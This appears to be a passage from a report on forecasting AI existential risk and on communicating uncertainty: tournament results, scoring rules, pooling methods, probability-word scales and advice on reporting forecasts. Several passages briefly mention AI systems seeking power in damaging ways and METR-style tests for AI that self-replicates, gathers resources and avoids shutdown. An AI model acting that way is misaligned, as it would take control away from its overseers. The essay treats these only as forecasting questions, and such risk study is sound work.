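The 2023 project supports them on this point. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both observations are true, but nobody has a neutral way to decide which one applies to AI, so neither group can use its reference class to convince the other. Still, the project identified the choice of starting point as one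 cause of the disagreement, which would have been harder if both groups had only said that the risk was "serious".

#### No tested theory

Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity even though it has never happened. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and they can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how much dust would darken the sky. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

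Even plentiful data may not be enough for a reliable estimate. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes a trend fitted to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends it to human extinction. This gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal warns against taking this figure seriously, because a slight bend in the trend could make it 1,000 times smaller.

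Some forecasters respond by dividing the question into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that each of these would happen by 2070, given the ones before it:

- Developers can build powerful AI systems that plan strategically, at an affordable price (65%).
- They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
- Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive (40%).
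- Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause great damage, such as more than $1 trillion (65%).

The product of the four numbers is about 14%, and Carlsmith's estimate for a full existential catastrophe was 5%. Splitting the forecast into steps lets critics say which one they doubt. But errors in the same direction compound, and if each number were a third lower, the product would be only 2.7%. Steps can also be more closely linked than they look. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination, and Silver's most likely mistake was treating the stages as nearly independent.

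Dividing the question also makes it easier to update. Some of the superforecasters answered a survey after the tournament. Their median tournament forecast for extinction by 2100 had been 0.225%, but in the survey they gave 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. In 2026, the answers of the LEAP expert panel implied a chance of roughly 60% that it will. A superforecaster who accepted that figure and still held to the 1% would have to put the overall risk at 0.6% or more. The definitions of AGI differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how evidence about one step can change an estimate that nobody can test directly.

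#### No way to check the forecaster

A forecaster with neither past frequencies nor a theory has to ask people to trust her judgement. This would be reasonable if she had a good record on similar questions, but errors about rare events barely affect a forecaster's score.

If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0.1% understates the chance tenfold, but her expected Brier score is only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 worse than that of a forecaster who says 1%. That difference is less than 1% of the accurate forecaster's expected score of 0.0099. If both answer the same 100 independent questions of this kind, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens and the forecaster who said 0.1% scores better. The accurate forecaster needs about 1,300 questions to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

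Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. F reports it exactly, while G never reports less than 1%. Assuming the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, they calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of outscoring G on the logarithmic score, and a trillion on the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of overstating small risks.

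That is too strong, because they assume that F and G answer different questions, so differences in question difficulty swamp the difference in skill. If F and G answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on the 99% of questions where they agree, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of these would have a true chance below 1%. Larger errors are easier to find. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, she has probably overstated the risk, since if her forecasts were right, there was only a 5% chance that none would happen.

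Researchers could therefore test people on rare events in general, but they can't show that skill at estimating deaths from lightning carries over to estimating the risk of extinction from AI. In the tournament, accuracy on short-run questions did not correlate with views on long-run risk, though the record was short. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn more when the questions for 2030 resolve.

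The tournament's organizers tried to get round the problem by rewarding participants for predicting each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. The fifth who did this best were less worried than the rest. Their median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. But these medians come from only 16 superforecasters and five experts, and the superforecasters scored better than the experts mainly because they predicted other superforecasters well. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, but this doesn't show that they misjudged the risk itself.

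Probabilities can be checked for consistency before any outcome is known. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction at 1 in a million, but says she would raise it to 1 in 1,000 if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. To be consistent, she must put the chance of such an attack at no more than 0.1%. If she thinks it is 1%, her probability of extinction has to be at least 1 in 100,000. Stating probabilities makes such contradictions easier to find, although consistent probabilities can still be wrong.

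#### Whether weak evidence supports inaction

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The tournament's figures give this some support. About 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meeting, and half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Readers discuss both figures in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and one suggests that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

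They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a policy should also work well if the risk turns out to be high.

Their answer is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a political principle that doesn't follow from anything about forecasting. Someone who thinks AI companies endanger everyone else could put the burden on the companies. The three premises are reasons to distrust any particular number, including a very low one, but they don't determine what a government should do while it lacks a good estimate.

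Another reader pointed out that estimates often don't make clear what they assume about policy. Scientists can calculate the risk an asteroid would pose if nobody tried to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. A low p(doom) may mean that the forecaster thinks the danger is small, or that they expect people to deal with it in time. In the second case, the low estimate is not a reason to do nothing.

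### Small probabilities depend on how people answer

The tournament's organizers also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The organizers then showed people from the same sample the chances of some familiar events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

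The second AI figure is 600,000 times lower than the first. Whatever the true risk is, at least one of the two is wrong by a factor of more than 770. titotal attributes the change to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Percentages bring to mind numbers between 1 and 100, while "1 in X" brings to mind lotteries. The experiment changed the format and added examples at the same time, so their effects can't be separated.

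Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a later test in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list of examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have been saying "as unlikely as anything you can name" rather than estimating a probability.

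An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among experts, who had already thought about the question, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect would still matter. A tenfold drop would turn the experts' 3% into 0.3%, below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Other surveys of the public also differ widely. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* estimates that the median US adult would put the likelihood of human extinction from AI at 15%, but that the most common answer would be about 1%, and 13% of adults would choose zero. The words people use to describe a probability can be just as hard to interpret. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist and put the chance at about 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their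 probability were about 1,000 times lower.

People tend to ignore very unlikely events until asked about them, and then give them too much weight, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. titotal describes one way this can happen. A man who knows nothing about volcanoes may say there is a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because 1% would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his attempt at humility makes his answer 700 times too high.

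Researchers can test formats for eliciting probabilities by asking about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings or falling refrigerators. Karger said in 2024 that Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats give more accurate answers, but Karger did not yet know whether this would hold up.

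### Pooling is a choice

A government that wants one number from the 2023 project has to combine 0.12% and 20%. The simple average is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, which the Good Judgment Project used as the basis of its pooled forecasts, gives 1.7%:

odds of 0.12% = 0.0012; odds of 20% = 0.25; √(0.0012 × 0.25) = 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%

The simple average is correct if one of the two groups has the right view of the world and each is equally likely to be right. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% under one view and 0.12% under the other, the overall chance is about 10%. These assumptions seem to fit a disagreement about whether the world changes slowly.

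The geometric mean suits forecasters who are all estimating the same thing and whose errors are as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten. If both groups learn something that triples the odds, the pooled odds triple too, so pooling before or after the news gives the same result. *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017) lists weighted averaging of log odds, a version of this method, among the ways to extract wisdom from crowds. Its evidence comes from questions that resolved, and hardly any of those involved such small probabilities.

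The two rules respond to extreme answers in opposite ways:

| Sceptics | Concerned | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 20% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 30 million | 20% | 10% | 0.009% |
| 0.12% | 50% | 25% | 3.4% |

The sceptics can't bring the simple average below 10% however sure they are, but a single sceptic who says exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else thinks.

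The Good Judgment Project also raised its pooled odds to a power, to account for people having different evidence. Here a power of 2 would give 0.03%, which is lower than either group's figure. This adjustment makes no sense for people who had spent eight weeks reading the same material, and researchers have no resolved extinction questions to estimate a better power from.

The median limits the effect of extreme answers but depends on who takes part. With 11 people on each side, adding one sceptic would make the median a sceptic's forecast. All of these methods can also produce a number that matches nobody's opinion. Reporting that sceptics say 0.12% and concerned experts say 20% is more informative than reporting either 1.7% or 10%, and it lets readers combine the forecasts in whichever way seems right to them.

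### Three ways to express weak evidence

Whether a vague forecast is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a government values the loss of everyone alive at $8,000 trillion, or $1 million a person, and is considering policies that would each remove one-hundredth of the extinction risk. Each policy is worth $80 trillion multiplied by the probability of extinction.

| Cost of the policy | Probability at which it breaks even | At 0.12% | At 20% |
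|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.0125% | worth it | worth it |
| $1 trillion | 1.25% | not worth it | worth it |
| $20 trillion | 25% | not worth it | not worth it |

The invented figure of one-hundredth matters as much as the probability, and for a real policy it would be just as hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if people count all the lives that might ever exist when they put a value on extinction, even a tiny probability can justify almost any policy. Pascal's wager similarly treats any chance of eternal reward as a reason to believe in God.

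#### A precise number with its resilience

A forecaster can give her best estimate along with its resilience, meaning how little she would expect it to change if she learned more. She might say "3%, but another month of study would probably move me by two points". Rounding the number to look modest would only discard information.

The resilience of an estimate matters when a government can wait. Suppose Maya and Leo both put the risk at 10%. Maya thinks no research in the next year would change her mind. Leo thinks a year's research will show that the risk is either 0.12% or 20%, with equal probability. If the government has to decide on the $1 trillion policy today, they would give the same advice, and the policy is well worth its cost. If waiting does little harm, the research is worth about $450 billion on Leo's view, because it has a 50% chance of saving the government from wasting about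 $900 billion.

The 2023 project measured something close to this by looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

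Both groups' estimates were therefore highly resilient, and they can't both be accurate. A forecast may hold steady because the evidence behind it is good or because the forecaster is stubborn. Other people's estimates are much less stable. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. The respondents' median probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. They had chosen to attend, and a talk by a sceptic might have moved them the other way.

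In practice, a statement of resilience easily gets lost, because a headline will repeat the 10% and leave out the rest. Also, few people have any record of how well they predict changes in their own opinions.

#### A range or a set of probabilities

Someone who says "between 0.1% and 20%" may be forecasting where their estimate would end up after more study, which is another way of stating its resilience. Or they may not favour any number within the range. Philosophers and statisticians call this an imprecise probability, and represent the person's belief by a set of probabilities instead of one. Its defenders ask why someone with thin evidence should say 3% and not 4%. A critic can answer that anyone willing to say which parts of the range are more plausible can take a weighted average and get a single probability.

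A decision-maker can test a policy at every probability in the set. In the table above, a range from 0.12% to 20% is enough to approve the $10 billion policy and reject the $20 trillion one without settling the argument about the risk. The $1 trillion policy passes at some probabilities in the range and fails at others. Some theorists would allow either choice there, and others would choose the policy with the best result in the worst case, which makes the decision depend on the most alarming probability in the set. The ends of the range also need a justification, because the $10 billion policy would no longer pass at every value if the bottom were 1 in 30 million.

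*Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) proposes a related method for forecasts from imperfect models, such as weather models. The forecaster issues betting odds that need not behave like probabilities. For example, a forecaster might pay at most 0.1 cents for a ticket worth $1 if an event happens, but demand at least 20 cents to sell one. The gap between the two prices expresses doubt about the forecast, and a user can compare the prices with the cost of protection. This works for weather because the bets soon pay out and a bad bookmaker loses money, but nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct.

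A range can also mislead readers who expect it to contain the true value at a known rate. That rate can't be measured when the range is of probabilities for a single event, because no one can find out whether the true chance was 5%.

#### No number

A forecaster can describe the danger in words, as Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They disagree with the content of the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk, which gives no probability, but they praise its bluntness. Governments don't need a probability to choose policies that seem useful whatever the risk is, or to ask forecasters to explain how a catastrophe might happen.

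People who give very different probabilities may also agree on priorities. When the tournament's organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among several risks to humanity, both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same response.

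Describing a risk only in words isn't enough when a policy is expensive. The $1 trillion policy is a bad idea if the risk is 0.12% and a good one if it is 20%, and "a serious but unlikely risk" could describe either. Officials who avoid numbers still have to approve or reject the policy, and rejecting it implies that they think the risk is below 1.25% or that the policy would work less well than its supporters claim. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to producing actionable forecasts of such risks, because feedback is slow and good indicators are hard to find. They propose improving the questions and explanations as well as the forecasts.

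A government could also agree in advance on what it would do if a warning sign appeared. METR's test for AI that copies itself and avoids shutdown is a candidate, because even the sceptics said that an AI passing it would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. They gave about a 1% chance that an AI would pass by 2030. If one did, then with the invented values above, the most they should be willing to pay for a policy that removes one-hundredth of the risk would rise from $80 billion to $800 billion.

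## How to report a forecast and its uncertainty

A government can make a bad decision even when its advisers judge the odds well, if they report those odds in words it misunderstands. Friedman and colleagues open their paper on rounding with an example from 1961, when President John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. The chiefs agreed among themselves that the chance of success was about 30%, but told Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and approved the invasion, which failed. In 1977 Gray still regretted not having insisted on figures.

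### Words for probabilities

Some organizations try to prevent such misunderstandings by defining each word. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, contains the official seven-term scale that the rounding study tested. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a similar scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research.

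| Term | US intelligence agencies | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

The two scales define some words differently, so an 85% chance is "very likely" on the intelligence scale but only "likely" on the IPCC's. The IPCC's categories also overlap, so "likely" can mean 70% or 95%. Under the IPCC's guidance, a distribution or a range such as 90–95% is preferable to a word when authors know enough to give one.

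The IPCC's guidance separates likelihood from confidence, which is the authors' judgement of how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and none of them stands for a probability. A forecaster might give a 50% chance both to heads on a fair coin and to an automated coder by 2030, with very high confidence about the coin and low confidence about the coder. Low confidence is similar to low resilience, since new evidence could change the probability a lot. The guidance also tells authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

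Analysts often blur the distinction between confidence and likelihood. National Intelligence University (2024) notes that the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes stated confidence without explaining it. ODNI's rules now forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but don't require them to state both. Friedman and colleagues cite the 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election, in which the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The key judgments used none of the report's probability terms, so a reader can't tell whether the National Security Agency thought the claim less likely or only had weaker evidence for it. Climate scientists have had similar trouble. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*,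 notes that the IPCC hasn't updated its framework since 2010, although critics say that authors apply it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are unclear.

Even a consistent scale doesn't help readers who ignore it. Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested sentences from IPCC reports on 25 groups of people in 24 countries, in 17 languages. According to the university news site Fordham Now, most people took "very likely" to mean about 70%, although the IPCC means at least 90%. They therefore saw about a 30% chance that the event would not happen, when the IPCC meant at most 10%. When the researchers printed the numbers next to the words, twice as many people understood the most extreme terms correctly.

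Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC always print a numerical range beside each probability word and let authors narrow the range, as in "likely (65%–75%)". Readers who prefer words would still have them, and everyone could see what the words mean.

### How readers respond to ranges

Many officials and scientists fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, some people read only a figure, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also read either a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives average ratings, with trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

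| What people read | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and verbal warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made people see more uncertainty without significantly reducing their trust. The verbal warning reduced trust in the number by one point, and in the writers by less. Across the first four experiments combined, ranges did lower trust in the number slightly, by about a quarter as much as verbal warnings did. A small drop is reasonable, because readers should rely less on a number when they learn it is uncertain.

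The result held for migration statistics, which are much more controversial, and among 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article. Some of those readers read that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They thought the figure was slightly less certain than other readers did, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

The researchers also found that adding the word "estimated" did not make people think a number was less certain, so a market research firm that writes "an estimated $714.0 billion" has not effectively warned its readers about the uncertainty. Halving or doubling the width of the range hardly changed people's sense of the uncertainty either. Readers notice that there is a range more than they notice its size, so a forecaster with a very wide range should also say in words that it is wide.

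AI Impacts' blog post *Paper Summary* concludes that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public is fine. That is a fair reading for official statistics, but every figure in the experiments it summarizes described the past or present, and most ranges were narrow. Van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle more with uncertainty about the future. A twenty-year range for the arrival of general AI might reduce trust more than the ranges tested did.

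### How officials respond to numerical probabilities

Critics of numerical probabilities in intelligence work worry instead that numbers make guesses look scientific and encourage officials to take risks. Friedman and colleagues found the opposite in their 2017 experiments with 407 national security officials and 3,017 members of the public online. Participants read about a proposed military operation, such as a raid to free three hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site and that, if so, a rescue was "very likely" to succeed. Others read 65% and 80% instead of those words.

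Among 199 officials who read the hostage story, support for the raid averaged 5.33 out of 7 when the story gave probabilities in words and 4.52 when it gave them in numbers. Support for waiting for more information averaged 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The online participants were also less willing to act when they saw numbers, but the overall difference in support was not statistically significant among the other 208 officials.

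One possible explanation is that "likely" and "very likely" together sound promising, while multiplying 65% by 80% gives only a 52% chance of finding and rescuing the hostages. The researchers don't know whether the numbers made people weigh the risks more carefully or just made them wary of acting on a numerical judgement.

On 35 questions about foreign policy, officials who gave their own estimates as percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven verbal terms. Their answers averaged 26 percentage points from 50%, against 19 for the verbal answers, and this excess certainty accounted for the gap. Other methods of converting the words into numbers reduced the gap to between 6% and 11%. Among participants with better than average accuracy, the gap was not significant.

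Training is the likely remedy for overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analyzed more than 60,000 judgments by officials from over 40 NATO members and partner countries, and found the officials overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to believing things that weren't true. According to ScienceBlog's *Military Leaders Think They Know More Than They Do*, statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 60% of the time. The same article reports that two minutes of training helped a lot.

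### Manski's case against "incredible certitude"

The economist Charles Manski argues that reporting exact predictions does the most harm in public policy. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), he uses "incredible certitude" to mean exact claims that the evidence can't support. His main example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates how proposed US laws would affect the federal budget. In 2010 it reported that President Obama's health care reform would cut deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. Manski cites the economist Alan Auerbach, who wrote that for some estimates of this kind an honest analyst could report half the figure or twice as much. Here that would mean a range from $69 billion to $276 billion.

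Manski uses "conventional certitude" for a prediction that everybody accepts without good reason, and "dueling certitudes" for exact predictions that contradict each other and rest on different assumptions. Estimates of AI's effect on productivity, which range from 0.66% over ten years to 13.4% over six, are close to dueling certitudes, although some of the sources present several scenarios.

He proposes that the CBO publish a low and a high figure for each law, such as the 10% and 90% quantiles. If Congress needs a single number for official purposes, the CBO can pick one from the range by a fixed rule.

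People who have worked in government tend to be sceptical of giving ranges. In a column for VoxEU, an economic policy website, Manski retells a story that President Lyndon Johnson, given a range by an economist, answered, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number". The economist Jerry Hausman made the same point about consulting: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point."

Manski considers three defences of this practice:

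- People can't cope with uncertainty. He finds little evidence for this as a general claim, because people differ widely in how they handle it.
- A single number makes decisions simpler. It does, but the simpler decision may be worse if the number is wrong.
- A number that everyone accepts helps people to coordinate. Both parties in Congress do use the CBO's figures, but Manski worries that this trust will collapse when somebody points out how weak the figures are.

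An official who needs a yes or no can also get one without false certainty. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, on the work of the European Food Safety Authority, explains how scientists can do this for decision-makers who want to hear "safe" or "not safe". If the decision-makers first define how certain they need to be before they call something safe, scientists can answer without qualification, because the definition already accounts for the uncertainty.

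British practice shows that governments can work with ranges, but also that people may ignore them. The UK government requires upper and lower bounds for the costs and benefits of proposed laws. From 1996 the Bank of England published its inflation forecasts as a "fan chart", with shaded bands of probability that widen over time. But MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* reports that Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, told the Bank to scrap the charts, partly because the public paid them little attention. Reuters (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Bank replaced its single forecast with three scenarios because of uncertainty about the Iran war. Scenarios are easier to discuss than a fan chart, but nobody can check their calibration unless each one has a probability.

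### A procedure for reporting a forecast

The evidence from these experiments, and from the record of past forecasts, supports seven steps.

1. State the event, the deadline and who will judge whether it happened. People who imagine a different event will misread every number that follows, as the 69-year gap between AI Impacts' two questions shows. Naming a judge also settles cases that the definition leaves open.

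2. Give at least three quantiles, usually 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that the event never happens. A single date doesn't show whether the outcome should have surprised the forecaster, and the two ends of a range don't show where between them she expects it. If a group is forecasting, its members should write down their numbers before they discuss them, because Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.

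3. Choose the number of digits by what would change a decision or a score. If a company will insure against an event only when its chance is above 3%, it needs to know whether the forecast is 2% or 4%. Between about 10% and 90%, steps of five points usually lose very little accuracy, as the rounding study suggests. For quantities that roughly follow a bell curve, rounding both ends of an 80% range to the nearest tenth of its width makes the expected interval score less than 1% worse.

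4. Report the model's range separately from the forecaster's own. Readers who see only the model's output may think it includes the chance that the model is wrong, which Mastrandrea and colleagues say experts tend to underestimate. Readers who see only the adjusted forecast can't tell how much of it is personal judgement. When a forecaster publishes both, as the AI Futures Project does, people can later score both and find out whether the adjustments helped.

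5. State the conditions, and how likely they are to hold. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2032 if governments don't restrict AI, and 20% if they do. If she thinks there is a 25% chance of restrictions, her overall forecast is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. A reader who sees only the 60% will probably take it for the overall forecast.

6. Publish all past forecasts with their scores, next to the scores of a simple rule such as extending the trend. Otherwise readers can't measure the coverage of the forecaster's ranges. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) is an example of an institution examining its own forecasts.

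7. Log every revision with its date and the reason. ODNI requires intelligence analysts to explain how new information or different reasoning changed their judgment. The reason matters because a date that moves after someone fixes a bug shows something different from one that moves after surprising news about AI. A log also lets readers notice if the forecast keeps moving in the same direction. ODNI also asks analysts to name, where appropriate, the signs that would change their minds.

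### Two invented claims, rewritten

The two claims below, and the records and beliefs behind them, are invented. The first is a typical market forecast:

> The global market for AI agents will grow from $37.19 billion in 2026 to $187.48 billion in 2031, a growth rate of 38.2% a year.

Suppose the firm has made 24 earlier five-year forecasts with known outcomes. The ratios of outcome to forecast have a median of 0.85, with 10% below 0.5 and 10% above 1.6. Multiplying $187.48 billion by these ratios gives a median of $159 billion and an 80% range from $94 billion to $300 billion. A tenth of the range's width is about $20 billion, so the firm can round to that:

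> Customers will spend about $160 billion on AI agents in 2031 (80% range: $100 billion to $300 billion), up from about $37 billion in 2026. This counts software that people buy to carry out multi-step tasks, but not chips or servers. An outside auditor will publish the 2031 total using the same definition. The range comes from the errors in all 24 of the firm's earlier five-year forecasts, which its website lists with their scores and revisions.

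The revised forecast omits the growth rate, which adds no information. The ends of the range correspond to growth of 22% and 52% a year, so the precision of "38.2%" was unjustified. The firm doesn't need to widen the range separately for doubt about its model, because its past errors already include those caused by its models. But the range will be too narrow if the market for AI agents is less predictable than the markets the firm forecast before.

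The second invented claim gives a month:

> Artificial general intelligence will arrive in March 2029.

Suppose this date is the median of a model that a forecaster ran in December 2026. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is missing something important, in which case she would expect a much longer wait. If both waits follow log-normal curves, with medians of 2.25 and 12 years and spreads (σ) of 0.8 and 1, the dates are:

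| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 2027 | 2029 | 2033 |
| If the model is missing something | 2030 | 2038 | 2070 |
| Combined, with weights of 70% and 30% | 2027 | 2030 | 2045 |

Doubt about the model moves the median by only a year but the 90% date by 12 years, so a forecaster who leaves it out can have a reasonable median and a range that is far too narrow. On the combined forecast, the chance that the milestone arrives in March 2029 itself is between 1% and 2%. She could write:

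> There is a 10% chance by 2027, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2045 that an AI system on sale will be able to do 90% of the tasks in a typical office job as well as an experienced employee. Three named judges will decide when this has happened. The model alone gives 2027, 2029 and 2033. The forecaster moved the last two dates later to allow for a 30% chance that the model is missing something important. All these dates assume that governments don't restrict AI. The forecaster's website lists her past scores and every revision.

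### What honest reporting costs

The honest version of the eight-word claim about general AI is more than ten times as long. That is too long for a headline, and an editor who shortens it will probably keep "2030" and cut the rest. In *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy*, which covers the debate over minimum alcohol prices in Scotland, an academic says that no one expects a minister to announce "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35". The academic would settle for an acknowledgement that the figure comes from a model.

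The forecaster can put the median and the range together at the start, as in "about $160 billion (80% range: $100 billion to $300 billion)". Van der Bles and colleagues recommend this format for statistics in the media, and it is short enough that editors may keep it. The definition, the conditions and the record can follow for readers who need them.

Lost attention is harder to recover. A reader comparing two market reports may think that a firm forecasting $187.48 billion knows more than one forecasting $100 billion to $300 billion, and buy the wrong report. The careful firm also has to find its old forecasts, keep its definitions constant and publish its misses, while a rival that does none of this has no visible misses.
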